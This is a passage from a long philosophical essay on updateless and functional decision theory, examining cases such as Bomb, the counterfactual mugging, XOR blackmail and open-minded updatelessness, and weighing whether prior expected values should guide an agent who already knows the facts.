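For someone who expects to take Left, though, the decision is very close. Her chance of being real is 10⁻²⁴, so taking Right is worth about 10⁻¹⁷ dollars to her. Assuming the real person will make the same choice she does, Left would be better if she gave the real person's $100 just one part in 10¹⁸ of the weight she gives her own money. The selfish argument works for her only if she has practically no concern for a person with her own memories and character. The decision isn't close for someone who expects to take Right, since she has an even chance of being the one who burns.

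As Dai noted, UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because a UDT agent's values apply to whole histories. The agent can value one copy above another, but it has to decide in advance how much weight each copy gets. A self-centred person wants to favour whichever copy she turns out to be.

The commenter discussing this with Dai under MacAskill's post proposed a way around it. A selfish person who has made no commitment and now sees the bomb could adopt UDT from that moment on, with values that count only the copies who made no commitment and saw a bomb. UDT can use these values because they apply to whole histories, and the commenter thinks it would then recommend Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with the proposal but replied that the person would no longer be selfish in the original sense. She would care about everyone who fitted a certain description, which is a strange thing for a selfish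 person to care about, and she might want to think for a long time before making the change. She probably couldn't make it binding either.

The commenter also suggested that, in simple cases like this one, a selfish person who had not yet opened her eyes would choose to value the total of what every possible "me" would get. That seems right, and it would lead her to take Left. But she can still reply that she made no commitment and that her values now are selfish. Dai admitted he had no answer to this unless we can show that such values are mistaken. I think this is a limitation of UDT as a theory for humans. Dai thinks it matters less for designed AI systems, since he sees no sense in giving them selfish values.

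### What a story can stipulate

Whoever writes a thought experiment can remove many of these doubts. Schmied says in a footnote that someone who faced this situation in real life should rethink all her assumptions and seriously wonder whether she had gone crazy. But the writer of a hypothetical problem decides what its character believes, so Schmied's narrator briefly wonders whether it is all a prank and dismisses the idea. The writer can also stipulate that the predictor errs no more often than the stated rate for people who would take Left, and that it didn't simulate anyone. Having someone assure the character that she is real would not be enough, because an accurate simulation of her would hear the same assurance.

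MacAskill also wants her to be certain what will happen if she takes either box. He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world, and replies that anything in her evidence has probability one and that near-certainty would do just as well for his purposes. Near-certainty is enough where the bomb is concerned, since someone who is 99.99% sure that it will kill her should obviously leave it alone, but it isn't enough for the predictor. An updateless agent who is 99.99% sure of the story is nearly certain by any ordinary standard, yet she takes Right. She takes Left only if we stipulate that she is more confident in the predictor than anyone is in something they read in a note.

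But an author can't stipulate how readers will react. We learned to judge dangerous situations in a world where q is never this small, and some of the horror at taking Left may come from sensibly refusing to believe the story. I doubt this explains all of it, though, because taking Left still looks odd when a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb. Left is then the better policy for any q below 10%, so ordinary doubts about the story no longer matter.

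The author also cannot simplify the case by leaving out the predictor. Suppose the story said only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100. Demski observes in his comments on MacAskill's draft that followers of CDT and EDT would regard this as exactly the same problem as before. An FDT agent would regard it as a completely different problem and take Right.

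## Does an expected value from before the facts were known still count afterwards?

The person looking at the bomb knows what will happen to her if she takes each box. Supporters of updateless choice think she should still choose by the expected value she could have calculated before she looked. Their critics think expected values should guide only people who don't yet know the facts.

MacAskill turned the critics' view into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each option would bring her should take the option with the best outcome. Part of the principle's appeal is that it requires no theory of expected value. CDT, EDT and FDT differ over which probabilities to weight the payoffs by, but an agent who is certain of the payoffs doesn't need to weight them. MacAskill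 therefore treats the principle as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and an FDT agent who takes Left violates it.

MacAskill says that near-certainty would do just as well, but he doesn't write out that version of the principle. The wording matters, because "Do whatever is best in the state you are almost certainly in" would be a bad rule. A homeowner who is 99.9% sure that her house won't burn down this year would never insure it, even if insurance cost $100 and a fire would cost her $500,000. A sensible version has to weight her remaining doubts by the stakes. In effect, a nearly certain agent would then take the option with the highest expected value by her present probabilities. That is good advice about insurance and about bombs, but it is just the ordinary method, including updating. An updateless theorist already rejects that method in cases like Bomb, so she is unlikely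 to accept this principle as neutral.

Besides ruling out burning to death, Guaranteed Payoffs requires a purely selfish traveller who has reached town to keep her money, and an agent who sees a million dollars in box B to take both boxes. Many people who reject taking Left would still pay the driver, so they need a weaker principle. Gauthier's test would work, because the traveller who pays is better off than if she had never been willing to pay, while the person who burns is far worse off than if she had never been willing to take Left.

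### Thirty years later

Bentham's Bulldog gives a case that is awkward even for Gauthier's test. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. His predictions are 99.9% accurate, and he wakes you only if he expects you to do it. Waking up is very good for you. You woke up thirty years ago and now have to decide whether to cut off your leg.

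The calculation is the same as in the hitchhiker case. If her waking life is worth L and losing the leg reduces that value by c, the policy of cutting has an expected value of 0.999(L − c) and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.001L. Cutting is the better policy unless losing a leg would remove more than about 99.9% of the value of her life, so an updateless agent cuts. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because the probability that she is awake is already 100% and cutting off her leg can't raise it.

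Defenders of FDT can call the person who burns in Bomb incredibly unlucky, but they can't say that here, because the predictor predicted this person correctly. Of every 1,000 people willing to cut, about 999 wake up and owe a leg, so the objection doesn't depend on a rare event.

One commenter under the post finds cutting intuitively correct and objects that "for no benefit" contradicts the set-up, in which people wake because they would cut. Bentham's Bulldog answers that you know when you decide that you won't benefit. Both descriptions are accurate, because the person's willingness to cut brought her thirty years of life but the cutting itself brings her nothing.

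The leg case also casts doubt on the most popular argument for updateless choice, which is that the traveller should obviously pay the driver. The driver took her to town expecting the fare, he receives it if she pays, and she owes him her life, whereas nobody receives the leg. None of these differences appears in the formula, so under it a selfish person has as much reason to cut off her leg as to pay a comparable fare. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg is probably responding to gratitude or fairness, and her verdict on the driver is then weak evidence that prior expected values matter.

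### A promise to nobody

Chris Leong, who drew the distinction between formal and effective pre-commitment, thinks that anyone who wants the person in the counterfactual mugging to act on a commitment she never made must explain why she should. After seeing the coin land tails, she may agree that she would have committed to paying if anyone had asked her, but nobody asked and she didn't commit. It is no use repeating that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, because she accepts that but denies that it is relevant now.

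Leong also explains why the mugging is harder to justify than Newcomb's problem. A person who takes only box B discovers that she was in effect committed to doing so all along, and is glad, because the box is full. The person who has seen tails can use the same reasoning to keep her money. If she refuses, she discovers that she was never committed to paying, and is $100 better off. Leong then supposes that Omega asks for her hand instead of her money, because Omega would have saved her life if the coin had landed the other way. It is hard to see why she should give up her hand because of a promise she never made.

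Leong later found the case for paying much stronger because of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. But he agreed with a critic that paying in that variant doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original problem.

The general theory of time-slice rationality, which the philosopher Brian Hedden defended in 2015, supports this kind of doubt. On this theory, what a person should rationally believe and do at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Her past and future selves have the same standing as other people. An earlier self, like a friend, may be worth consulting if she knew something useful, but she has no authority. In Bomb, the earlier self knew less because she hadn't seen inside the box. Hedden accepts that a series of choices can leave someone worse off even though each choice was rational when she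 made it. He compares this to a group whose members each act rationally but end up with a result that is bad for all of them.

Time-slice rationality is a serious problem for the narrator of Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, who takes Left because he can't bring himself to betray his past self. It is less of a problem for someone who never mentions past selves. A person standing in front of the boxes can calculate a prior expected value on the spot, using the probabilities she now thinks are right for someone who hasn't looked, though it is difficult to say which probabilities those are. Because she does this calculation herself in the present, she isn't obeying a past self. Hedden's view leaves open whether she should act on the result.

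### The best plan for the whole tree

Demski thinks she should, because in his view the critics have left out most of the problem. In his reply under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that the description of Bomb implies that other things could have happened, so we may insist on counting them. Under his standard, prior-optimality, we judge a theory by how its followers do in the whole arrangement.

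A decision tree makes this easier to see. The tree starts at a single point and branches wherever chance or a choice settles something, until every path ends in a payoff. Bomb has four stages:

1. The predictor examines the person's policy to find out what she would do on seeing a bomb.
2. Chance determines whether the predictor gets this right, which she nearly always does.
3. The predictor plants a bomb in Left or leaves it empty.
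4. The person looks at the boxes and chooses.

We could solve the tree by working backwards from the end. If the person sees a bomb, Right costs her $100 and Left kills her, so the plan is to take Right. If Left is empty, the plan is to take Left. A predictor who finds that she would take Right on seeing a bomb almost always plants one, so the plan costs her about $100.

Alternatively, we could write down every complete plan and compare their averages over the whole tree. Taking Left whatever she sees then loses almost nothing on average and beats all the other plans. But it includes a step that is terrible for her when she has to take it. Game theorists often require a plan to be the best one available from each point onwards, and Demski describes UDT as throwing out that requirement.

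In most trees the two methods agree. The prior expected value of a policy π is

EV(π) = Σ P(*o*) · V(*o*, π(*o*)),

where *o* ranges over the things the agent might observe, P(*o*) is the prior probability that she observes *o*, and V(*o*, π(*o*)) is her average payoff if she observes *o* and responds as the policy directs. Ordinarily, her response to one observation affects only that observation's term in the sum. She can therefore get the highest total by choosing the best response to each observation separately, which is exactly what an agent who updates does.

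This no longer works when a predictor takes her responses into account. In Bomb, her response to a bomb changes how likely she is to see one. The probability is ε if she would take Left and 1 − ε if she would take Right. In the counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails is one half whatever she would do, but her response to tails changes her payoff on heads. If she chooses the best response to each observation separately, she misses these effects and gets a lower total.

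Demski has since developed the idea in an essay called *coherent care*. He uses "decision-point" for what many philosophers call a decision problem, which consists of an agent's state of mind and the acts available to her. He uses "decision problem" for a process that could take any decision procedure as input. The process may consult the procedure several times, as a predictor does, and ends with a payoff and a record of what happened. A good procedure has a high average payoff across a wide range of these problems.

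He also wants problems to be "calibrated", so that the agent's beliefs match what happens when someone with her procedure is in the problem. It would be unfair to give her false odds and then blame her for choosing badly. The smoking case fails this test for CDT agents. They all smoke, so a CDT agent who knows this about herself must doubt either the statistics or their relevance to her. Bomb can pass if the error rate is accurate for people who would take Left.

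These definitions make the comparison between policies precise, but they don't refute MacAskill. Someone who thinks decision theory should advise a person already at a decision point can accept all of these definitions and still ask what the person should do there.

### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill objects that someone who has discovered she prefers hummus sandwiches should not order avocado just because of an old belief. The example was meant to show that judging choices by a prior is absurd even when no predictor is involved.

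An example shows why Demski's reply succeeds. Suppose the customer gets 10 units of enjoyment from the sandwich she prefers and 6 from the other, and that before tasting them she was 70% sure she would prefer avocado. If she always orders avocado, her prior expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If she orders whichever she turns out to prefer, it is 10. So ignoring what she has learned is a bad policy even when judged by her earlier beliefs.

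The result MacAskill feared requires a predictor. In a second hypothetical café, the owner perfectly predicts what each customer would order if she found that she preferred hummus. If she would still order avocado, he gives her a gift worth 20 units at the door.

| Policy | Ordinary café | Café with a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always order avocado | 8.8 | 28.8 |
| Always order hummus | 7.2 | 7.2 |
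| Order the one she prefers | 10 | 10 |
| Order the one she likes less | 6 | 26 |

An updateless customer in the second café always orders avocado. If she finds that she prefers hummus, she still eats the avocado sandwich, even though she already has the gift. A critic can object to this for the same reason he objected to leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box. The original example fails because the customer's tastes don't depend on what she would order. As Demski says, the best policy in that example is equivalent to updating, and the two differ only in problems like Bomb and the transparent boxes.

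### The gambler who can still walk away

Demski compares Bomb's critics to a gambler, but the gambler has no decision left to make once he has lost his bet. To make the cases more alike, suppose he owes a stranger $100 and could leave without paying. Most people would tell him to pay, but he gave his word, and the stranger would have paid him if he had won. Now suppose a bookmaker you have never heard of writes to say that he entered you in a bet at very favourable odds, that he would certainly have sent you any winnings, and that you lost. Few people would send him $100. The gambler example shows that we shouldn't judge a bet by its result, which doesn't imply that anyone should honour a bet she would have accepted but didn't.

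Closing the boxes would also turn Bomb into an ordinary gamble. If the person had to choose before looking, and the predictor had forecast that choice, taking Left would be far safer than crossing a road, and EDT agents would take it too. Someone who would take Left from closed boxes and Right from open ones may fully understand the probabilities but think that seeing the bomb makes a difference.

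A commenter under Bentham's Bulldog's post tried to mock this attitude with "Lottery Decision Theory". A ticket costs $100 and has a one-in-10²⁴ chance of winning $1 million. You obviously shouldn't buy it, even if, "unbeknownst to you", this is the one time you would win. The commenter thinks critics of FDT make the same mistake as someone who says you should buy the ticket when they start from the one case in which the predictor was wrong.

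The parody fails because of the word "unbeknownst". The person in Bomb can see the bomb, and as other commenters point out, you should certainly buy a lottery ticket if you know it will win. An updateless agent agrees, since "buy the ticket only if you can see that it is the winner" is the best policy for the whole tree. She would choose differently from everyone else only if we again added a predictor. Suppose the organisers send $100 to each person they predict would turn down a ticket she could see was the winner. Turning it down is then worth $100 as a policy, and buying it is worth practically nothing, because the winning ticket almost never turns up. So an updateless agent who is looking at the winning ticket refuses a million dollars, having already received her $100, which is at least as odd as the behaviour the parody was supposed to defend.

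The same commenter says we shouldn't judge decision theories by events that nobody would encounter in a million lifetimes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in every case, so a single wrong answer refutes it. He adds that a bad outcome doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. His reply seems right for theories meant to identify which acts are rational. But an engineer who wants a machine to do well on average could reasonably ignore such a rare case.

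A different example in the same discussion is more favourable to updateless choice. You can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 or losing $1, but the loser can always call the bet a joke and refuse to pay. The other player predicts people well and takes the bet seriously only if he expects you to. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever she loses, because paying is then a pure loss. The other player therefore never pays her either, and she misses out on an average gain of 50 cents a bet. Here the stakes are small, the sacrifice comes up half the time, and the situation resembles much of ordinary life. Someone conceded this disadvantage, replying that CDT was already known to give people unfortunate dispositions. That reply leaves open why the loser should pay this time if nobody will ever bet with her again.

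### Refusing to imagine the bomb

Some defenders of FDT reject the question. If you ask one of them to suppose that she sees a bomb in Left, she says she will suppose there is no bomb, because that would follow from her taking Left. Demski takes a similar idea from Nate Soares's essay *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. Certain agents cannot get into some situations, and Demski counts this in their favour.

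Refusing to consider what to do on seeing a bomb would be reasonable if the predictor were perfect, but MacAskill's predictor can err. An updateless agent also has little basis for refusing, because her policy has to include a response to every possible observation, and the predictor's forecast depends on her response to seeing a bomb. She can't work out that response without supposing that she sees one.

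A more careful version of the argument divides the problem into two cases. If you take Left, there is no bomb if the predictor read you correctly, and you burn if she misread you. This is true, but you still have to decide how much weight to give each case. Before you look, the first case has almost all the weight. Once you see a bomb, you can't both take Left and be someone she read correctly. The argument favours Left only if you keep using the earlier weights, and whether you should is the question at issue.

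*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) tries to avoid that question by denying that the agent knows the facts. It objects to MacAskill's claim that an FDT agent takes Left in "full knowledge" that she will burn. In its example, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide which of two identical white rooms you wake in, and you can't tell which one it is. You may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. The essay says it makes no sense to ask whether you should take it given that the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did. According to the essay, MacAskill makes the same mistake, since a person who sees a bomb may be the predictor's simulation.

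The question about tails still makes sense. If the coin landed tails, taking the box would cost you $100, so you would be better off leaving it. You can't use that answer, because you don't know how the coin landed. If the person in Bomb is equally ignorant, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her, and an agent who updates might take Left as well. So the defence protects FDT from MacAskill's principle but gives no reason to count old expected values once the facts are known. As a commenter under the essay points out, the defence also covers only predictors who simulate people, while FDT would still recommend Left if the predictor analysed her brain instead.

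### Changing one's mind about a closed shop

Demski's answer to Leong comes closer to explaining why the earlier calculation should matter to someone who knows the facts. You might plan to go to the grocery store and reasonably change your mind on learning that it is closed. But it would be strange to decide in advance to go even if the store is closed, and then turn back on learning that it is, because you would have learned only what your plan already allowed for. A CDT agent thinking about future muggings does something similar. She wants her future self to pay if Omega asks for $100 on tails, but when Omega does ask, she decides that she shouldn't.

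A causal decision theorist can reply that being willing to pay influences Omega's forecast, while paying afterwards influences nothing. Going to a closed store has no such benefit beforehand, so the shopper's change of mind has no innocent explanation. This reply shows that the CDT agent isn't contradicting herself. But her earlier and later preferences still conflict, since she would gladly have paid beforehand to bind her later self, who now refuses.

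*coherent care* treats that conflict as the real fault. Demski doesn't accept that policies and acts raise separate questions, each with its own answer. He argues that an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that serve shared purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. So good advice shouldn't set some of an agent's decisions against others. Hedden would disagree, because he thinks a person at two different times is in much the same position as two people, who may rationally work against each other.

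Demski's principle also depends on what the agent cares about. The parts of a shark live or die together, but the person who sees a bomb has nothing to gain from the histories in which the box was empty. Demski allows that an agent may want money only in the real world, in which case how Omega's coin actually lands helps determine her goals. She can then refuse to pay without her decisions conflicting. If everything she might learn affects her goals in this way, she behaves exactly like an agent who updates. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out, but it suggests that consistency gives the person in front of the bomb a reason to take Left only if she still cares about what happens in histories she now knows she isn't in, weighted by their original odds.

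### How far the arguments reach

Three claims about prior expected value are distinct: that it is a clear way to compare policies, that it is useful for planning, and that it gives someone a reason to act once she knows the facts.

The comparison is clear as long as we have a prior and know how the predictor responds to each policy. Demski's definitions and his answer to the sandwich objection establish this much. Guaranteed Payoffs, the leg case and time-slice rationality don't count against it, since a critic can accept them and still agree that one policy has a higher average than another. Needing a prior is a real drawback, as *coherent care* admits, because CDT and EDT agents can choose using only their present beliefs, plus some causal information for CDT.

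Hardly anyone disputes that the comparison is useful for planning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* praises the LessWrong writers for asking what sort of agent to be, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that it is better overall to be someone who doesn't give in to blackmail. The coin bet and the evidence about who ends up richer show that a person should want to be updateless before the predictor makes a forecast, and may have good reason to bind herself if she can.

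Neither of these points gives the person in front of the bomb a reason to take Left. She can admit that her policy was the best one and that she would have bound herself to it, and still ask why she should burn. The gambler's case is different from hers because he has no choice left to make, and the case of the white rooms is different because she knows what is in the box. Only the argument from consistency applies to her situation, and she can reject it if she no longer cares about the histories in which Left was empty.

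The critics haven't proved their case either. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that only what can still happen should count, which updateless theorists deny. The leg and bomb examples make that assumption attractive but don't prove it. But Leong seems right that anyone who recommends an act that brings a certain and terrible loss needs to say what outweighs it, since everyone agrees that such a loss is a reason against the act. Even Demski asks for less than the theory might suggest. In his exchange with Leong, he says that how an agent handles a single counterfactual mugging is "kind of its own business" and depends on its prior, and he thinks the only clear mistake would be to go on refusing forever.

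## Which past self, with which beliefs, sets the terms?

If the right response to a counterfactual mugging depends on a prior, we need to know whose prior and when she held it. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin at noon, out of your sight. At half past twelve, a friend who saw the coin, and whose reports are right 199 times in 200, tells you that it landed tails. At one o'clock Omega shows you the coin, which did land tails, explains the game and asks for $100. Omega predicts perfectly, and you have made no actual commitment.

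At noon you gave heads a probability of 50%. If someone had described the game to you then, paying would have had an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 and an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50, so you would have committed to paying. By a quarter to one you gave heads only 0.5%. The expected gain was then 0.005 × $10,000 = $50 and the expected cost was 0.995 × $100 = $99.50, so you would have committed to refusing. Both past selves reasoned correctly and neither had seen the coin, so what you would have committed to depends on which of them we choose.

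Some news doesn't cause this trouble. Suppose your friend had told you instead that the coin was bent and landed heads only once in 200 tosses. Your noon self didn't know this, but a policy can treat bent and fair coins differently. As long as Omega's payment depends on what you would do knowing about the bend, her best policy is to refuse when the coin is bent this way, and your later self agrees. News of the result is different because, if the coin had landed heads, your friend would probably have told you so, and Omega would still have paid you based on what you would have done after hearing "tails". The choice of moment matters when your response to one piece of news affects your payoff in cases where you would have heard something else.

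### Candidates for the past self

The natural candidate is yourself just before the observation that made the sacrifice look pointless, but in this example that observation could be either your friend's report or the sight of the coin. If we always go back to just before the last observation, an agent who learns the result through many small hints will have a "past self" who is already almost certain of it, so she will act much like an agent who updates. A commenter on Schmied's post suggests imagining the commitment at any time before you first learned that you would face the problem. But noon and a quarter to one both qualify, and you would set different terms at each.

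Another candidate is yourself on the day you adopted the policy of honouring such commitments. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call this moment "time 0". Schmied invites his readers to choose it on the spot by making his "great commitment", a resolution always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This candidate has the advantage of a real date and real beliefs. However, two people with the same evidence today could then owe Omega different things because they made the resolution at different times. Someone who never made it has no such date, although supporters of updateless choice think she should pay too.

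Meacham uses the agent's initial degrees of belief and offers three readings of "initial". They could be the first beliefs she ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to favor her first beliefs over her last ones. They could be the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, which philosophers call her ur-priors. Or they could be the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation, as Dennis Whitcomb suggested.

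Meacham's formula also uses the agent's initial utilities. Someone who once cared only about other people's happiness and now cares only about money would have to act on values she has given up. Meacham therefore gives a second formula, which uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial beliefs might have been. Suppose you can't remember whether you initially gave heads a probability of 50% or 0.5%, and you think the two are equally likely. Paying had an expected value of $4,950 if you gave heads 50% and −$49.50 if you gave it 0.5%. The average is about $2,450, so you pay.

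You can now respect the judgment of an idealised self who has today's understanding without today's evidence, but understanding is hard to separate from evidence. You know from evidence that coins land heads about half the time and that honest people usually mean what they say. A being with no evidence would have little reason to think Omega more likely than No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Going further back therefore removes the information we need for the calculation, while staying close to the present lets in the evidence we meant to exclude.

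In the example of the friend, noon seems the better choice because the friend's report is the same kind of evidence as seeing the coin. But this verdict comes from deciding which evidence to ignore, not from the idea of a past self, which is a convenient name for someone who lacks that evidence.

### When the other branch was never possible

*Counterfactual Mugging* describes a variant in which Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, treating odd as heads and even as tails. Suppose Omega tells you that the digit is even and asks for $100. Before hearing this, you would have given "odd" a probability of 50%, so paying would have looked as good as it does with a coin. But the digit could not have been odd, so the branch in which Omega pays you $10,000 contains a contradiction.

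Here your self of a moment ago would have paid, but an ideal reasoner would not, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one, with or without evidence. To get her to pay, we would have to make her as limited at arithmetic as you are, and specify how limited that is. Omega might equally ask for $100 on the grounds that the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4, is even. At the age of six you would have given "odd" 50%, but hardly anyone would pay $100 now because of what they didn't know at six. The prior also has to cover how Omega picked the digit, since otherwise anyone could look up even digits first and collect $100 from every updateless agent they met.

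The result of a physical coin flip can be as settled in advance as a digit of pi. If the laws of nature and the state of the world at dawn fixed the result, the coin was never going to land heads. Schmied argues that once the agent learns this, any theory that updates will leave out the heads branch, even if the theory ranks whole dispositions instead of single acts. But a world with a slightly different state at dawn is consistent, unlike a world with a different pi, so someone could reasonably pay in the coin case and refuse in the digit case.

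One rule that gives this result is to ignore observations but accept the results of calculations. It is hard to apply because people learn most of their arithmetic by observation. When you read the digit off a calculator's screen, you observe something and learn a mathematical truth at the same time. Macé and colleagues leave open how to treat mathematical uncertainty.

### A letter about termites

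Sometimes the choice of moment looks harder than it is. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, describes a case the paper calls XOR blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor has found out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

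- the rumour is false, and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and you will not pay.

LessWrong's *Termite dilemma* records Yudkowsky's objection to calling the letter blackmail in the ordinary sense. In that version, the predictor expressly denies having put the termites in the building.

If you pay after receiving the letter, you have no termites and lose $1,000. If you refuse, you have termites and lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, because paying is good news about the termites, but a CDT agent refuses, because nothing she does now can affect them.

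In a hypothetical group of 1,000 homeowners, ten have termites. If all 1,000 would pay, the predictor writes to the 990 whose houses are sound and collects $990,000. If none would pay, she writes to the ten with termites and collects nothing. Being willing to pay changes who receives the letter and costs money, but ten houses have termites either way.

To put this as a prior expected value, let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The expected losses are

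Loss (pay) = *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000,

Loss (refuse) = *t* × $1,000,000.

At *t* = 1%, a payer's expected loss is $10,990 and a refuser's is $10,000. (The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts the $1,000 against a payer even when she gets no letter, which slightly overstates the cost of paying but doesn't change which policy is better.) Refusing is still the better policy if the predictor makes mistakes, whatever her error rate. She may write to the wrong people, but a refuser never pays her and a payer sometimes does.

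The commitment therefore has to date from before the letter arrived, because an EDT agent who first thought about committing with the letter in her hand would commit to paying. But it doesn't have to predate the termites, which may have moved in years ago. The commenter under Schmied's post points out that the termites are no obstacle because she learns about them only after she has received the letter and chosen. The order in which she learns things is what matters, and it can differ from the order in which they happened.

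### Commitments that cover only later predictions

The actual timing of events matters again for an agent who starts from CDT. She has a reason to bind herself before a prediction but none afterwards, as in Joyce's case of the psychologist and the bank deposit.

A commitment she makes today therefore covers only predictions that depend on what she is like from today onwards. It leaves out predictors who studied her earlier or worked from her genes or upbringing. It also leaves out a copy of her made yesterday, because binding herself does not bind the copy. An FDT agent would take all of these into account if they depended on the same decision procedure.

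Schmied calls this the "Son-of-CDT issue", after the agent that a CDT agent would turn herself into. He thinks humans can practically ignore it, because nobody has been predicting us closely enough to distinguish a person who will later make the great commitment from one who already follows FDT. That seems right about drivers in deserts, who judge a traveller by how her face looks when they meet her.

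Schmied's theory is less clearly right about his own version of Bomb, in which Omega is long dead. If Omega made his forecast before the narrator made the great commitment, a narrator who committed for causal reasons would have excluded this forecast from the commitment, and he could take the Right box without breaking it. He is bound to take Left only if his commitment counts as evidence about what Omega forecast, or is connected with the forecast in the way FDT describes. Schmied treats the choice between these connections as a separate question and suggests that his theory works with EDT. But he also says that making the great commitment is good by definition. That holds only after the agent has decided what a commitment can affect, and a CDT agent will decide that it can affect less than Schmied thinks.

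### Priors that left something out

A past self may also have been badly wrong. In Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega collects $100 on tails, then returns a week later with the same request, based on the same toss. The updateless agent's prior still gives heads 50%, so her expected value calculation comes out the same and she pays again. After a year of weekly requests, she has paid $5,200 over one toss that she knew all along had landed tails. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* observes that plain UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The agent can respond to what she sees, but it never changes her prior.

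A prior can also leave out a possibility entirely. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to keep going even when she sees him keep going, he foresees this and swerves. This policy is her best one as long as all drivers are like him.

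But some drivers may be crazy and keep going whatever she does. If *p* is the probability of meeting one, her policy of never swerving is worth −10*p*, while the policy of swerving when he keeps going is worth −1. So she should be willing to swerve if *p* is above one in ten. Suppose she has never thought of crazy drivers. She adopts the policy of never swerving, sees the other car keep coming, and only then thinks of them.

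A "closed-minded" updateless agent sticks to her plan and may crash. An "open-minded" one asks what probability, as she now sees it, she should have given to crazy drivers at time 0, and follows the policy that would then have been best. She revises her old prior but still ignores the evidence, whereas ordinary updating would lead her to infer that the driver is probably crazy because he kept going. How to revise the prior is an open question. Macé and colleagues mention a popular proposal that preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new one, and it has critics.

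The same repair could save the person in Bomb. Suppose she had never considered that a murderer might put a bomb in every Left box and invent a story about a predictor, and she thinks of this only when she sees the bomb. If she decides that she should have given the murderer a probability above 1 in 100,000 before she looked, she takes Right. An accurate predictor would have foreseen this reasoning and planted a bomb, so her willingness to revise her prior costs her $100, which seems cheap. But the repair can't help someone who had already considered the murderer and sensibly given him one chance in a billion, because her prior has no omission to correct and she still takes Left.

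Open-mindedness has a more general drawback, which is that others can exploit it. An ordinary driver who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can keep going to put the idea in her head. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her repaired prior, and they prefer following the policy.

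Their concern is partly practical, since they fear that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant. The structure of Chicken creates the pressure to rush. If two updateless drivers each think, before learning anything about the other, that there is less than a one in ten chance of meeting someone who won't give way, both commit to keep going and they crash. One reader of Schmied's post, who had apparently just made the great commitment, wonders whether it now requires demanding $9 whenever two people have $10 to divide.

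An agent can't avoid committing in ignorance by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, an opponent who can predict it could take advantage. If it doesn't, she has in effect fixed it in advance, without knowing the facts.

### Caring less about what did not happen

An agent can give unrealised branches some weight without giving them their full original weight. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid only $101 on heads. The policy of paying has a prior expected value of 50 cents, so a fully updateless agent pays the $100 even after seeing tails. An agent who gave the heads branch even slightly less weight would keep the money.

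One way to write this down is to score each policy by

*w* × (prior expected value) + (1 − *w*) × (expected value by present beliefs).

She is updateless if *w* is 1 and updates fully if it is 0. By her present beliefs, paying Omega costs her $100, so in the $101 game she pays only if 0.50*w* > 100(1 − *w*), or *w* is above 0.995. The table gives the corresponding figures for some other cases, with the same error rates and values as before (ε is 0.01 for the boxes, Omega is perfect, and death in Bomb costs $10 million).

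| Sacrifice | She makes it if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| Leaving $1,000 beside a full box B | about 0.001 |
| Paying Omega $100 on tails, $10,000 on heads | about 0.02 |
| Paying Omega $100 on tails, $101 on heads | about 0.995 |
| Taking Left in Bomb | about 0.99999 |

Someone who set *w* at one half would leave the thousand dollars behind and pay Omega in the original mugging, but would refuse in the $101 game and would not burn. Many people have roughly these intuitions. The compromise also fits Dai's point that humans seem to care about themselves in particular, since *w* could measure how much a person cares about her other possible selves.

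The proposal doesn't remove the conflict between earlier and later selves, though. Before any observation, the agent's prior and present beliefs are the same, so *w* has no effect. She therefore ranks the policies as an updateless agent does, and she would pay to stop her later self from using any *w* below 1. The proposal also doesn't specify what *w* should be, and it still requires a prior.

### Counting the same evidence twice

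The commenters and Schmied also discuss an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that would push an EDT agent towards ignoring all her observations. In his example, you initially think a mathematical statement X has a 50% chance of being true. Your calculator, which is right 99% of the time, displays "true". Someone then offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You should now be 99% sure of X, but the remaining 1% chance of losing $1,000 makes the bet terrible.

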